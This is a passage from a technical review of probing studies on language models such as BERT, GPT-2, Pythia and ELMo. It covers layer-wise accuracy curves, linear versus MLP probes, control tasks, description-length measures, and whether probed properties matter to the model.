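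Probe scores can also stay level while the model's dependence on the information changes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of the same two sizes of Pythia, at 19 points during training. They also measured how sensitive the model's next-word loss was to the directions the probes used. For several properties, probe scores climbed to a plateau while this sensitivity rose to a peak and fell. For subject–verb agreement, sensitivity first peaked before the model's grammatical choices improved.

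BERT can prefer the wrong verb form even when a probe reads the subject's number correctly from its last layer. The probe is wrong in 0.6% of sentences, while BERT prefers the wrong form in about 1.4%. If both figures refer to the same test sentences, the probe is right and BERT is wrong in at least 0.8% of them, or about 2,400 sentences.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) points to one way this could happen. It used one probe to read the required number at BERT's masked position and another to read a verb's number from the verb's own vector. The first probe was equally accurate for rare and common verbs, but the second probe's accuracy depended heavily on how common the verb was. BERT may therefore encode that a singular verb is needed without reliably encoding which form of a rare verb is singular.

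### What the MLP probes' lead could mean

The MLP probes' consistent lead is not conclusive evidence that these models encode number nonlinearly, partly because the search gave the MLP probes 36 attempts and the linear probes four. Judging by the size of the test set, about 30,000 sentences were available for choosing settings, about 5,000 of them with a distractor, and balancing would have reduced both figures. With 5,000 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 88% is about half a point, so a small lead for the distractor could come partly from picking the best of many similar probes. This is less plausible for the subject, where the validation set is larger, and chance alone would be unlikely to favour the MLP probe every time.

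A real lead could still come from work that the probe does. Suppose the vector at the blank contains three things, each in a perfectly linear form: the number of the nearest noun, $a$; the number of the noun before it, $b$; and a flag $s$, which is 1 if the nearest noun is the subject and 0 if it belongs to a prepositional phrase. Let $a$ and $b$ be $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural. If one of these two nouns is the subject, its number is

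$$y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

This formula multiplies entries together, and no linear boundary classifies every combination correctly. Where the two nouns disagree, the boundary has to follow $a$ when $s=1$ and $b$ when $s=0$. An MLP probe can learn to switch between them, so it would beat the linear probe at this layer even though the model had stored every entry linearly and had not yet computed the subject's number.

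At least in BERT, the last layer provides some evidence against a mainly nonlinear encoding of subject number. MLP probes are more accurate than linear ones there too, but in the February version a purely linear edit was enough to completely switch the MLP validation probe's prediction of the subject's number.

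## Other properties in BERT, GPT-2, Pythia and newer models

The subject-number curves come from the position where a model predicts a verb, so they partly show information arriving from another word. Most other studies probe a word at its own position, where some of the information is present from the start, or probe a whole sentence. In those studies, accuracy can fall across layers, stay flat, peak in the middle layers or zigzag.

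### The early picture from BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of older language software, which used separate programs to label parts of speech, then work out sentence structure, then deal with meaning. In BERT, part of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing). Li and Subramani summarize the research from those years as finding surface features and word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle, and meaning and context at the top. BERT also seems to need deeper layers when a subject and its verb are far apart, which fits the high subject-number accuracy at its last layer.

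The 2019 order rests on two measures, and neither is an ordinary accuracy curve. For the first, the researchers trained one probe per property on a weighted average of all the layers, and let training choose the weights:

$$m = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

Training adjusts $a_\ell$ and $\gamma$ together with the probe. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to one, so $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$ is a weighted average of the layer numbers, which the researchers call the centre of gravity. A low centre of gravity means the probe puts most of its weight on early layers.

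A layer's influence on the weighted average depends on the length of its vectors as well as on its weight. Suppose layers 1 and 12 contain the same information in the same form, but the vectors at layer 12 are ten times as long. For the two layers to contribute equally, layer 1 needs a weight of 10/11 and layer 12 a weight of 1/11, which puts the centre of gravity at layer 2. With vectors of equal length, it would be at 6.5. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) showed that learned weights can mislead for this reason. The paper used description length instead, and found that linguistic information was concentrated in deeper layers in ELECTRA and in earlier ones in XLNet, two models related to BERT.

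Learned weights have other weaknesses. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers share much of their content, and a probe can often move weight between them with little effect on its performance. The weights also reflect only the probe's training data. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that they don't show how much a layer matters for sentences the probe hasn't seen.

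The second measure avoids the problem of vector length by comparing scores instead of weights. The researchers trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain at layer $\ell$ is the improvement from adding that layer, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}(0..\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(0..\ell-1), \qquad \bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell\ge1} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\ge1} \Delta_\ell}.$$

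If the scores for layers 0 to 3 were 80%, 90%, 92% and 92%, the gains would be 10, 2 and 0 points, and the expected layer would be $(1\times10 + 2\times2)/12 \approx 1.2$. The expected layer is a better guide to where a property becomes readable than the layer with the highest accuracy, which here is tied between layers 2 and 3. But because it is an average, it doesn't show how widely the gains are spread. Two properties can have different expected layers even when probe accuracy for both improves over most of the model, so ordering properties by expected layer isn't evidence of separate stages.

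Later work supports the order more than the idea of stages. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* tested four tasks in a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT and found roughly the same sequence in both. The most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and a closer look at part of speech didn't support a neatly ordered pipeline. Li and Subramani cite a 2022 re-examination by Niu, Lu and Penn, who argued that depth alone doesn't explain the pattern. The division into syntax and meaning still shapes research such as *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), which uses part-of-speech tagging to test for syntax in BERT's early layers, and sentiment analysis and question answering to test for meaning in the late ones.

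### Syntax, grammaticality and discourse

Probe accuracy for sentence structure most often peaks in the middle layers. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, scaled the results of several methods so that each method's best layer scored 1.0. The middle layers scored highest for syntax in BERT, multilingual BERT and GPT-2. In translation models, the peak was at the top of the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, so it was again in the middle of the whole process. The survey suggests that the first layers handle simple relations, such as which token comes next, while the last ones specialise in the training task.

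How sharp the peak looks depends partly on the method. The survey found flatter curves for trained probes than for methods that extract sentence structure without training on labelled examples. This is probably because a trained probe can learn to combine weak traces of the structure, which raises its score at the first and last layers.

Probes can also test whether a model's vectors distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Decoding Probing* (2024) did this with minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "the boy locks the door" and "the boy lock the door". It measured how many layers of GPT-2 XL a probe needs to reach a given score. It excluded tasks on which GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored above 0.9, leaving 41 tasks that cover 12 grammatical phenomena. Syntax needed the fewest layers, morphology (the forms of words)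 needed more, and phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning needed the most, about 20 of the model's 48. More complex sentences also needed more layers.

In this ordering, morphology comes after syntax, whereas the early picture of BERT places word forms in the lowest layers. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A probe can tell from the vector for "keys" that the word is plural before any layer has run, but judging whether a verb has the right form requires comparing it with another word. Removing the tasks that fixed word vectors can solve also removes the easiest cases. The accuracy curve for "morphology" can therefore be early or late, depending on whether the probe has to identify a form or check it against its context.

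Accuracy curves are less regular for properties that span several sentences. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (2021) tested several models layer by layer and found that most scores rose and fell with depth. On tasks such as predicting the connective between two clauses, BERT and ALBERT did poorly in their early layers, while BART did well, but its advantage was limited to layers 1 to 6, which make up its encoder. Choosing the right ending for a short story was an exception, as every model seemed to improve with depth.

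### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani's comparison is the widest that includes BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia. The July 2026 version covers 25 models and six languages. Their probes predict each labelled word's lemma (dictionary form) and inflection (grammatical form). For "locked", the lemma is "lock" and the inflection is past tense. The English data has 7,848 lemmas and eight inflection labels. The linear probe uses ridge regression, and the MLP probe has one hidden layer of 64 units.

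The accuracy curves for lemma and inflection are very different. In an early version of the study with 16 models, the linear probe identified the lemma with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, and its accuracy fell steadily with depth. The drop was steepest in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a newer relative of BERT, from about 90% to 30%. Pythia-6.9B kept the highest accuracy in the later layers. For inflection, the linear and nonlinear probes both stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer of every model. Models had similar curves with and without instruction training.

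One explanation for the decline is that a next-word model no longer needs information about the current word once it has computed its prediction for the next one. This fits GPT-2 and Pythia well but BERT less well, since BERT predicts words at their own positions. However, BERT's training loss applies to only 15% of tokens, so it doesn't directly train the model to retain the word at the other positions.

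Word identity may also last as long as it does only because each layer adds to the existing representation. Li and Subramani separately probed the output of the attention heads, averaged within each layer. In the middle layers, lemma accuracy fell to 20–40% on this output but was still 60–90% on the full representation. Attention in these layers therefore seems to add little information about which word is at that position, and most of what the probe reads from the full representation probably comes from earlier layers. Inflection accuracy was 70–100% on both, and somewhat higher on the full representation.

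Differences between model families are harder to interpret because the models divide words differently. GPT-2 splits about 42% of the words in this data into several tokens and Pythia about 39%, but BERT splits only 7%. The probe reads the last token, so in GPT-2 the representation it reads often starts from a fragment of the word, and attention has to bring in the rest. The sentences are also short, at 6.5 words on average, so the curves are little evidence of how these properties behave in long contexts.

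A flat inflection curve can hide large differences between labels. In BERT-Base, the linear probe averaged 75.9% accuracy across layers on superlatives such as "tallest", while the MLP probe averaged 93.9%. Because superlatives are rare, this 18-point difference changes overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so the linear separability gap for inflection can stay within about two points of zero. The linear probe uses ridge regression, which fits its scores to zeros and ones by squared error and tends to give rare labels low scores even when a linear boundary could separate them. The MLP probe could therefore be more accurate even if BERT encodes superlatives linearly.

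### When the linear probe wins

The early version concluded that models encode word identity linearly in early layers and increasingly nonlinearly in later ones. The evidence was a gap for English lemmas that was positive in most models, at 0.1 to 0.3, and grew with depth. But the gap depends heavily on the model. These are average accuracies across layers for the lemmas of English nouns:

| Model | Entries per vector | Linear probe | MLP probe | Gap |
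|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 63.6% | 77.5% | +13.9 points |
| BERT-Large | 1,024 | 68.4% | 81.3% | +12.9 points |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 63.1% | 67.8% | +4.7 points |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 71.3% | 77.4% | +6.1 points |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 85.6% | 77.4% | −8.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 77.6% | 79.8% | +2.2 points |

In the April 2026 revision, the MLP probe outperforms the linear probe at every reported depth of BERT-Base and underperforms it at every reported depth of Pythia-6.9B. The largest gap is at the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where the linear probe reaches 53.0% and the MLP probe 7.5%.

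A gap this negative means that the MLP probe has failed to extract information that is there. One likely cause is its 64-unit hidden layer, which makes it compute every lemma's score from 64 numbers. To be sure of matching a linear probe, an MLP probe needs two hidden units for each independent direction the linear probe uses. With eight inflection labels, there are at most eight such directions, so 16 units are enough. With thousands of lemmas, a linear probe on BERT-Base can use all 768 directions, and matching it this way takes 1,536 units.

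The number of adjustable weights shows the same reversal. These counts follow from the published formulas, which leave out the offsets:

| Task and model | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 inflection labels, BERT-Base | 6,144 | 49,664 |
| 7,848 lemmas, BERT-Base | 6,027,264 | 551,424 |
| 7,848 lemmas, Pythia-6.9B | 32,145,408 | 764,416 |

The MLP probe has eight times as many weights as the linear probe for inflection, but for lemmas in Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe has 42 times as many as the MLP probe. Calling the MLP "the more flexible probe" is therefore misleading for lemmas, because it can learn nonlinear boundaries but has far fewer weights to encode thousands of them.

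Width can't be the whole explanation, since the same 64 units do well on BERT. The amount of training data probably matters too, since the English training set has only about 38,000 words, or roughly five per lemma, and many lemmas appear fewer times.

The MLP probe's step-by-step training also works poorly when the vectors vary mostly along one direction, unless researchers rescale them first. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, one direction accounts for at least 70% of the variance and three directions account for 90%. In BERT-Base's last layer, it takes 192 directions to reach 70% and 446 to reach 90%. This difference could explain why the MLP probe does especially badly on GPT-2 Small.

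The results in other languages also suggest that the data matters. The caption of a plot in the study describes lemma gaps as negative for all models in Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The accuracy tables, however, disagree for French:

| Language | Labelled words | Lemmas | Words per lemma | Models in which the linear probe wins on nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44,166 | 11,184 | 3.9 | 6 of 6 |
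| German | 84,710 | 24,140 | 3.5 | 5 of 6 |
| French | 115,847 | 13,804 | 8.4 | 0 of 6 |

Five of the six models tested in each language are the same for Chinese, German and French: the multilingual model mT5-Base and two sizes of Qwen2.5, each with and without instruction training. In all five, the linear probe is more accurate on Chinese and German nouns, while the MLP probe is more accurate on French ones. The MLP probe may need several examples of each lemma before its flexibility helps, which is a simpler explanation than all five models encoding word identity nonlinearly only in French.

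For a task with many labels, the gap (MLP probe accuracy minus linear probe accuracy) combines what the MLP probe gains from nonlinear boundaries with what it loses from a narrow hidden layer and difficult training. A clearly positive gap is still some evidence that the MLP probe reads information the linear one can't, though a better linear fitting method might close part of it. We can infer almost nothing from a negative gap about the form in which the model holds the property. A trend in the gap across layers is also ambiguous, because the gap can grow when the linear probe gets worse while the MLP probe stays at a limit set by its width. A fairer comparison would fit both probes with the same loss and give the MLP probe a direct linear path alongside its hidden layer, so that it could in principle always match the linear probe.

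In their final abstract, Li and Subramani make the weaker claim that word identity "increasingly weakens with depth", which is closer to what their curves support.

### Control labels and training checkpoints

Li and Subramani also trained their probes on control labels, which are arbitrary but stay the same for each word. For inflection, accuracy was 40 to 60 points higher on the real labels than on the control labels, and the difference was especially large in later layers. For lemmas, the difference was close to zero in every model, at every layer and for both kinds of probe. Li and Subramani conclude that the models encode inflection in a general way, while the probes recover word identity mostly by memorising.

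The result for lemmas is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a lemma is almost a control label itself. Most words always have the same lemma, and a probe has to learn to connect "keys" with "key" much as it would learn an arbitrary label. A probe that recognised individual words perfectly would therefore do well on both the real labels and the arbitrary ones, and the difference would be near zero. The low figure shows that probes gain little from what different forms of the same word have in common, but it doesn't show that word identity is missing from the vectors. Li and Subramani say the result is perhaps unsurprising, given how many lemmas there are and how rare most of them are.

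The April 2026 revision uses control labels to redefine the linear separability gap. If $A$ is accuracy on the real labels and $C$ is accuracy on the control labels, the new gap is

$$(A^{\mathrm{MLP}} - C^{\mathrm{MLP}}) - (A^{\mathrm{linear}} - C^{\mathrm{linear}}) = (A^{\mathrm{MLP}} - A^{\mathrm{linear}}) - (C^{\mathrm{MLP}} - C^{\mathrm{linear}}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the old gap, and the second is the MLP probe's advantage on arbitrary labels. If a narrow hidden layer lowers both of the MLP probe's scores by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect. But the new gap can be negative even when the two probes are equally accurate on the real property, because the MLP probe is better at memorising arbitrary labels. A value of −0.2 therefore means different things in the two versions, and readers can't compare the figures directly.

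Li and Subramani probed training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B to see when the curves take shape. In OLMo-2, inflection accuracy was already flat across layers at the earliest checkpoint, after 5,000 of 928,000 training steps. Lemma accuracy was higher in early checkpoints than in later ones. The amount of word identity a probe can read at a given layer therefore changes during training, so the architecture alone doesn't determine it.

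### Which shapes recur

High, flat accuracy for inflection is the most consistent pattern across models, appearing in BERT, GPT-2, Pythia and newer families with both linear and MLP probes. But with random forests, which combine many decision trees, Li and Subramani found accuracy of only 65% to 90%, declining with depth. A random forest is nonlinear, but each of its decisions usually compares a single entry of the vector with a threshold. It can therefore be inaccurate when a model spreads a property over many entries, which a weighted sum handles easily. A researcher who used only random forests might have concluded that inflection fades in the later layers.

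The flat curve can also hide changes in the vectors. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. Li and Subramani interpret this as compression into a small space that represents inflection cleanly. But one direction could hardly separate eight inflection labels and thousands of lemmas, and the probes still recover many of both, so they must rely largely on directions along which the vectors vary very little. A few entries with very large values could produce the same variance figures without any loss of detail elsewhere.

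The decline in linear lemma accuracy also appears across model families, though its steepness varies. The MLP probe's curve is flatter in English. Syntax accuracy often peaks in the middle layers of BERT and GPT-2, but the peak's height depends on the method and its position depends on the model. For discourse, results differ so much between tasks and models that no single curve shape describes them.

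Li and Subramani cite a 2025 finding by Skean and colleagues that vectors from the middle layers of newer language models often transfer better to other tasks than vectors from the last layer. This is compatible with the lemma curve, which is highest near the input, and the subject-number curve for BERT, which is highest at the output. Vectors that work well across many tasks may not be the best ones for recovering the original word or predicting the next one.

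## Tests of whether the accuracy comes from the model or from the probe

A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word, even if the model has computed nothing about the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control labels to measure how accurate a probe can be through memorising alone. Li and Subramani later used the same kind of labels for lemmas and inflection.

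### Arbitrary labels for words

A control task keeps the vectors, the type of probe and the set of possible labels, but replaces the real labels with random ones. The researcher draws one label for each distinct word, and every occurrence of that word then has the same label in any sentence. Suppose the property is part of speech, and the draw gives "verb" to "boy" and "noun" to "lock":

| Word | Sentence | Real label | Control label |
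|---|---|---|---|
| boy | the boy opens the door | noun | verb |
| boy | a boy sleeps | noun | verb |
| lock | the lock broke | noun | noun |
| lock | they lock the door | verb | noun |

The model can't have learned these labels, because they were assigned at random after it was trained. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label, so it has to guess for words that weren't in the probe's training data. If 95% of the test words were in that data and half of the guesses are right, the highest possible control accuracy is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 97.5\%$.

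Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as random labels for inputs, but each word needs to keep the same label throughout. If the labels were redrawn for every example, no probe could predict them on held-out examples, so even a probe that only memorised words would seem to pass the test.

Control-task selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang measured it for 45 part-of-speech tags on the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo:

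| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large MLP probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. Its lead on the real labels is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech nonlinearly. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also made the probes more selective. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off entries during training, did not reliably help.

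The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun. If so, the probe was adding a distinction that was not in the model's vectors.

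Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its labels, but the probe may not have done so on the real task.

### Two layers in opposite orders

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two context-sensitive layers with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's ordinary word embeddings. These are the linear probe's results, with control accuracy worked out from the published selectivity:

| Vectors | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
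|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 points |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 points |

Layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from layer 1 and that knowing the word helps to predict its part of speech. Accuracy may therefore fall from layer 1 to layer 2 because words become harder to identify, even if the model's encoding of part of speech hasn't weakened. The same could happen for any property that depends mostly on the word itself in BERT or GPT-2, where lemma accuracy falls with depth.

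The control column also shows a weakness of the method. Control accuracy is supposed to measure what the probe can learn on its own, but here the same type of probe scores between 65% and 76% depending on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this problem after a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if control accuracy came from the probe alone, the probe should learn the arbitrary labels from any representation.

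Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify words at that layer, so a layer can become more selective just by losing information about word identity. Pimentel and colleagues add that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is to memorise the tag of every word in the training data and guess the most frequent tag for other words.

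Control tasks can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching a vector from a model's written reasoning into the model would succeed. Patching worked more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One control shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other relationship between the vectors and the labels. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels.

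Researchers could run a similar control for subject number by shuffling the labels among sentences whose nearest noun has the same number. A probe that reads only the nearest noun would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Models with random weights

The untrained layer in Hewitt and Liang's comparison scored less than a point below ELMo. Zhang and Bowman had already found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) that untrained networks do surprisingly well. They studied LSTMs, the older kind of network that ELMo is built from, which processes a sentence one word at a time. They compared an LSTM frozen at its random starting weights with others trained to predict words, translate or reproduce text.

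The MLP probes predicted part of speech and "supertags", 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table compares the first layer of the untrained LSTM with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The baseline assigns each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Task | Share of probe training data | Baseline | Untrained | Trained |
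|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

Random weights still mix neighbouring words into each vector. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes identified those neighbours and, given a lot of training data, memorised which combinations went with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word. Probes on the untrained LSTM were more accurate than probes on any trained one, so the trained models' advantage in tagging can't come from preserving the neighbouring words better.

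The shape of an accuracy curve can also come from the architecture. When the probes were trained on all the available data, part-of-speech accuracy in the untrained LSTM fell from 93.7% in layer 1 to 90.5% in layer 2. In the trained language model it was 96.7% and 96.9%. Training therefore added 3.0 points at layer 1 and 6.4 at layer 2, a difference that the trained model's nearly equal scores don't show. The untrained baseline has to be measured at every layer, and it has to have the same architecture as the trained model, so these LSTM figures can't be used as a baseline for BERT or GPT-2.

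### Description length

Using less training data or a smaller probe makes real labels easier to tell apart from arbitrary ones, but researchers have to choose the amount of data or the size of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes how hard the labels are for the probe to learn.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits she needs, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

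The online code does this without sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same random start, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to send the next block of labels.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, with the total roughly doubling each time, until Bob has all the labels.

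If $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$ are the blocks, $y_j$ and $h_j$ are the label and vector of example $j$, and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks, the description length is

$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block.

Suppose we have 1,000 grammatical subjects, each labeled singular or plural. Encoding the first 100 labels takes one bit each. At layer A, a probe trained on those 100 gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 100 subjects. After retraining, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the other 800. The total is about 100 + 32 + 59 = 191 bits. If the probe at layer B reaches only 0.6 on the middle 100 but the same 0.95 on the last 800, the total is about 100 + 74 + 59 = 233 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but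 grammatical number was harder to learn from layer B.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Description length, real labels | Description length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
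| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on arbitrary labels than on real part-of-speech labels, because a word always has the same arbitrary label but its part of speech sometimes depends on context. However, the arbitrary labels take nearly twice as many bits to encode, since the probe has to learn them word by word.

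Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which counts the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_j \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid h_j)}\Big].$$

Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the probe, and the second is the code length for the labels. Training with this loss removes hidden units that add more to the first term than they take off the second. At layer 1, the probe's hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels. So a large MLP probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but predicting part of speech doesn't require that capacity.

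Description length also clearly separated layers 1 and 2 across random seeds, while accuracy did not. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%).

Measured in bits, layer 1 ranks ahead of layer 2, the reverse of Hewitt and Liang's ranking by selectivity. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control result, not because of the change to bits. The real labels save 419 kilobits compared with the control labels at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, so a selectivity score in bits would also favour layer 2. Conditional probing, which allows for what the embedding already provides, also put layer 1 slightly ahead. Most likely, a probe can learn part of speech a little more easily from layer 1, and can identify words much less easily from layer 2.

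Small differences between layers remain uncertain even with this measure. For named entities and for relations between words, the variational code gave the best result at layer 1, while the online code gave the best result at layer 2.

### What a weak probe can miss

Hewitt and Liang's results on sentence structure suggest that nonlinear probes are worth using too, even though their most selective probes were linear or nearly so. The task was to find the word that each word depends on, as a subject depends on its verb. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words from products of their vectors' entries, reached 89.0%, while MLP probes reached 92.3% with one hidden layer and 93.9% with two. After the probes were tuned for selectivity, the best MLP probe still led by 92.8% to 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure isn't available to a bilinear probe.

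A researcher who used only the most selective probe would have missed that information, and the layer curve could then show it appearing at the wrong layer. If a model computes a property in a nonlinear form at layer 5 and makes it linear at layer 9, a linear probe's accuracy will start to rise four layers late. Using the strongest available probe, as Pimentel and colleagues advise, avoids this delay but removes any protection against memorising.

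Description length makes the choice between simple and complex probes less absolute, because better predictions of the labels can offset a probe's complexity. But it measures how easy a property is to learn, so a property that the model encodes in a complicated way will still score poorly.

### Properties the model did not need

Even if a probe passes all these tests and reads the subject's number from the vectors, that information may not have helped the model do its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless for the task during training.

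Their models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which every subject was singular, so number couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze both models and trained MLP probes on sentences with singular and plural subjects. They did the same for tense and for the number of the object. These are the results for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence:

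| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. The probes could not have scored well by memorising words, because the relevant words in their test sentences never appeared in their training sentences. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the models started from random word vectors instead, subject-number accuracy dropped to 68.5% with ordinary data and 69.1% with number held constant, still well above the baseline.

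The automatic labels used for filtering agreed with the reference labels for subject number only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably stayed in the "singular" data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained an LSTM to predict whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy far above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. With shorter vectors, the probe did worse while the model did its own task just as well, so spare capacity may partly explain the probe's success.

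None of these models was a transformer, and BERT and GPT-2 train on general text, where few properties are completely useless. But the experiments show that a probe may succeed on a property the model doesn't need for its training task. The grammatical number of a distractor such as "keys", which a probe can read, could be such a property.

### Relying on a correlated property

A probe can appear to measure one property while partly measuring another. Researchers have long known that a probe will use a correlated property if this improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when using the correlated property doesn't improve accuracy.

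Suppose each vector has two entries, $z_1$ for the subject's number and $z_2$ for the distractor's, where positive means singular. The training data has two singular subjects, at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and two plural ones, at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. A probe that uses only $z_1$ classifies all four correctly, and the closest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies all four correctly, but every example is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its boundary. Training that maximizes the margin therefore produces equal weights. The resulting probe misclassifies a new singular subject at $(1,-2)$ because the sum of the entries is negative, while the probe that uses only $z_1$ classifies it correctly.

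Kumar and colleagues' proof covers linear probes that maximise the margin. It assumes that the irrelevant entries also separate the examples closest to the boundary, here $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Training a linear probe on cross-entropy approaches the maximum-margin solution if the labels are linearly separable and training goes on long enough.

In this example, the signs of the two entries are uncorrelated across the training data, the kind of balance Canby and colleagues created for their validation probes. This balance removes the most obvious reason for a probe to use the distractor, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will ignore it. If subject signals happen to be unusually clear in the sentences where the two nouns disagree, the probe can still give the distractor some weight. A rise in the accuracy curve for subject number could then partly reflect a clearer encoding of the distractor.

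### The same board with different labels

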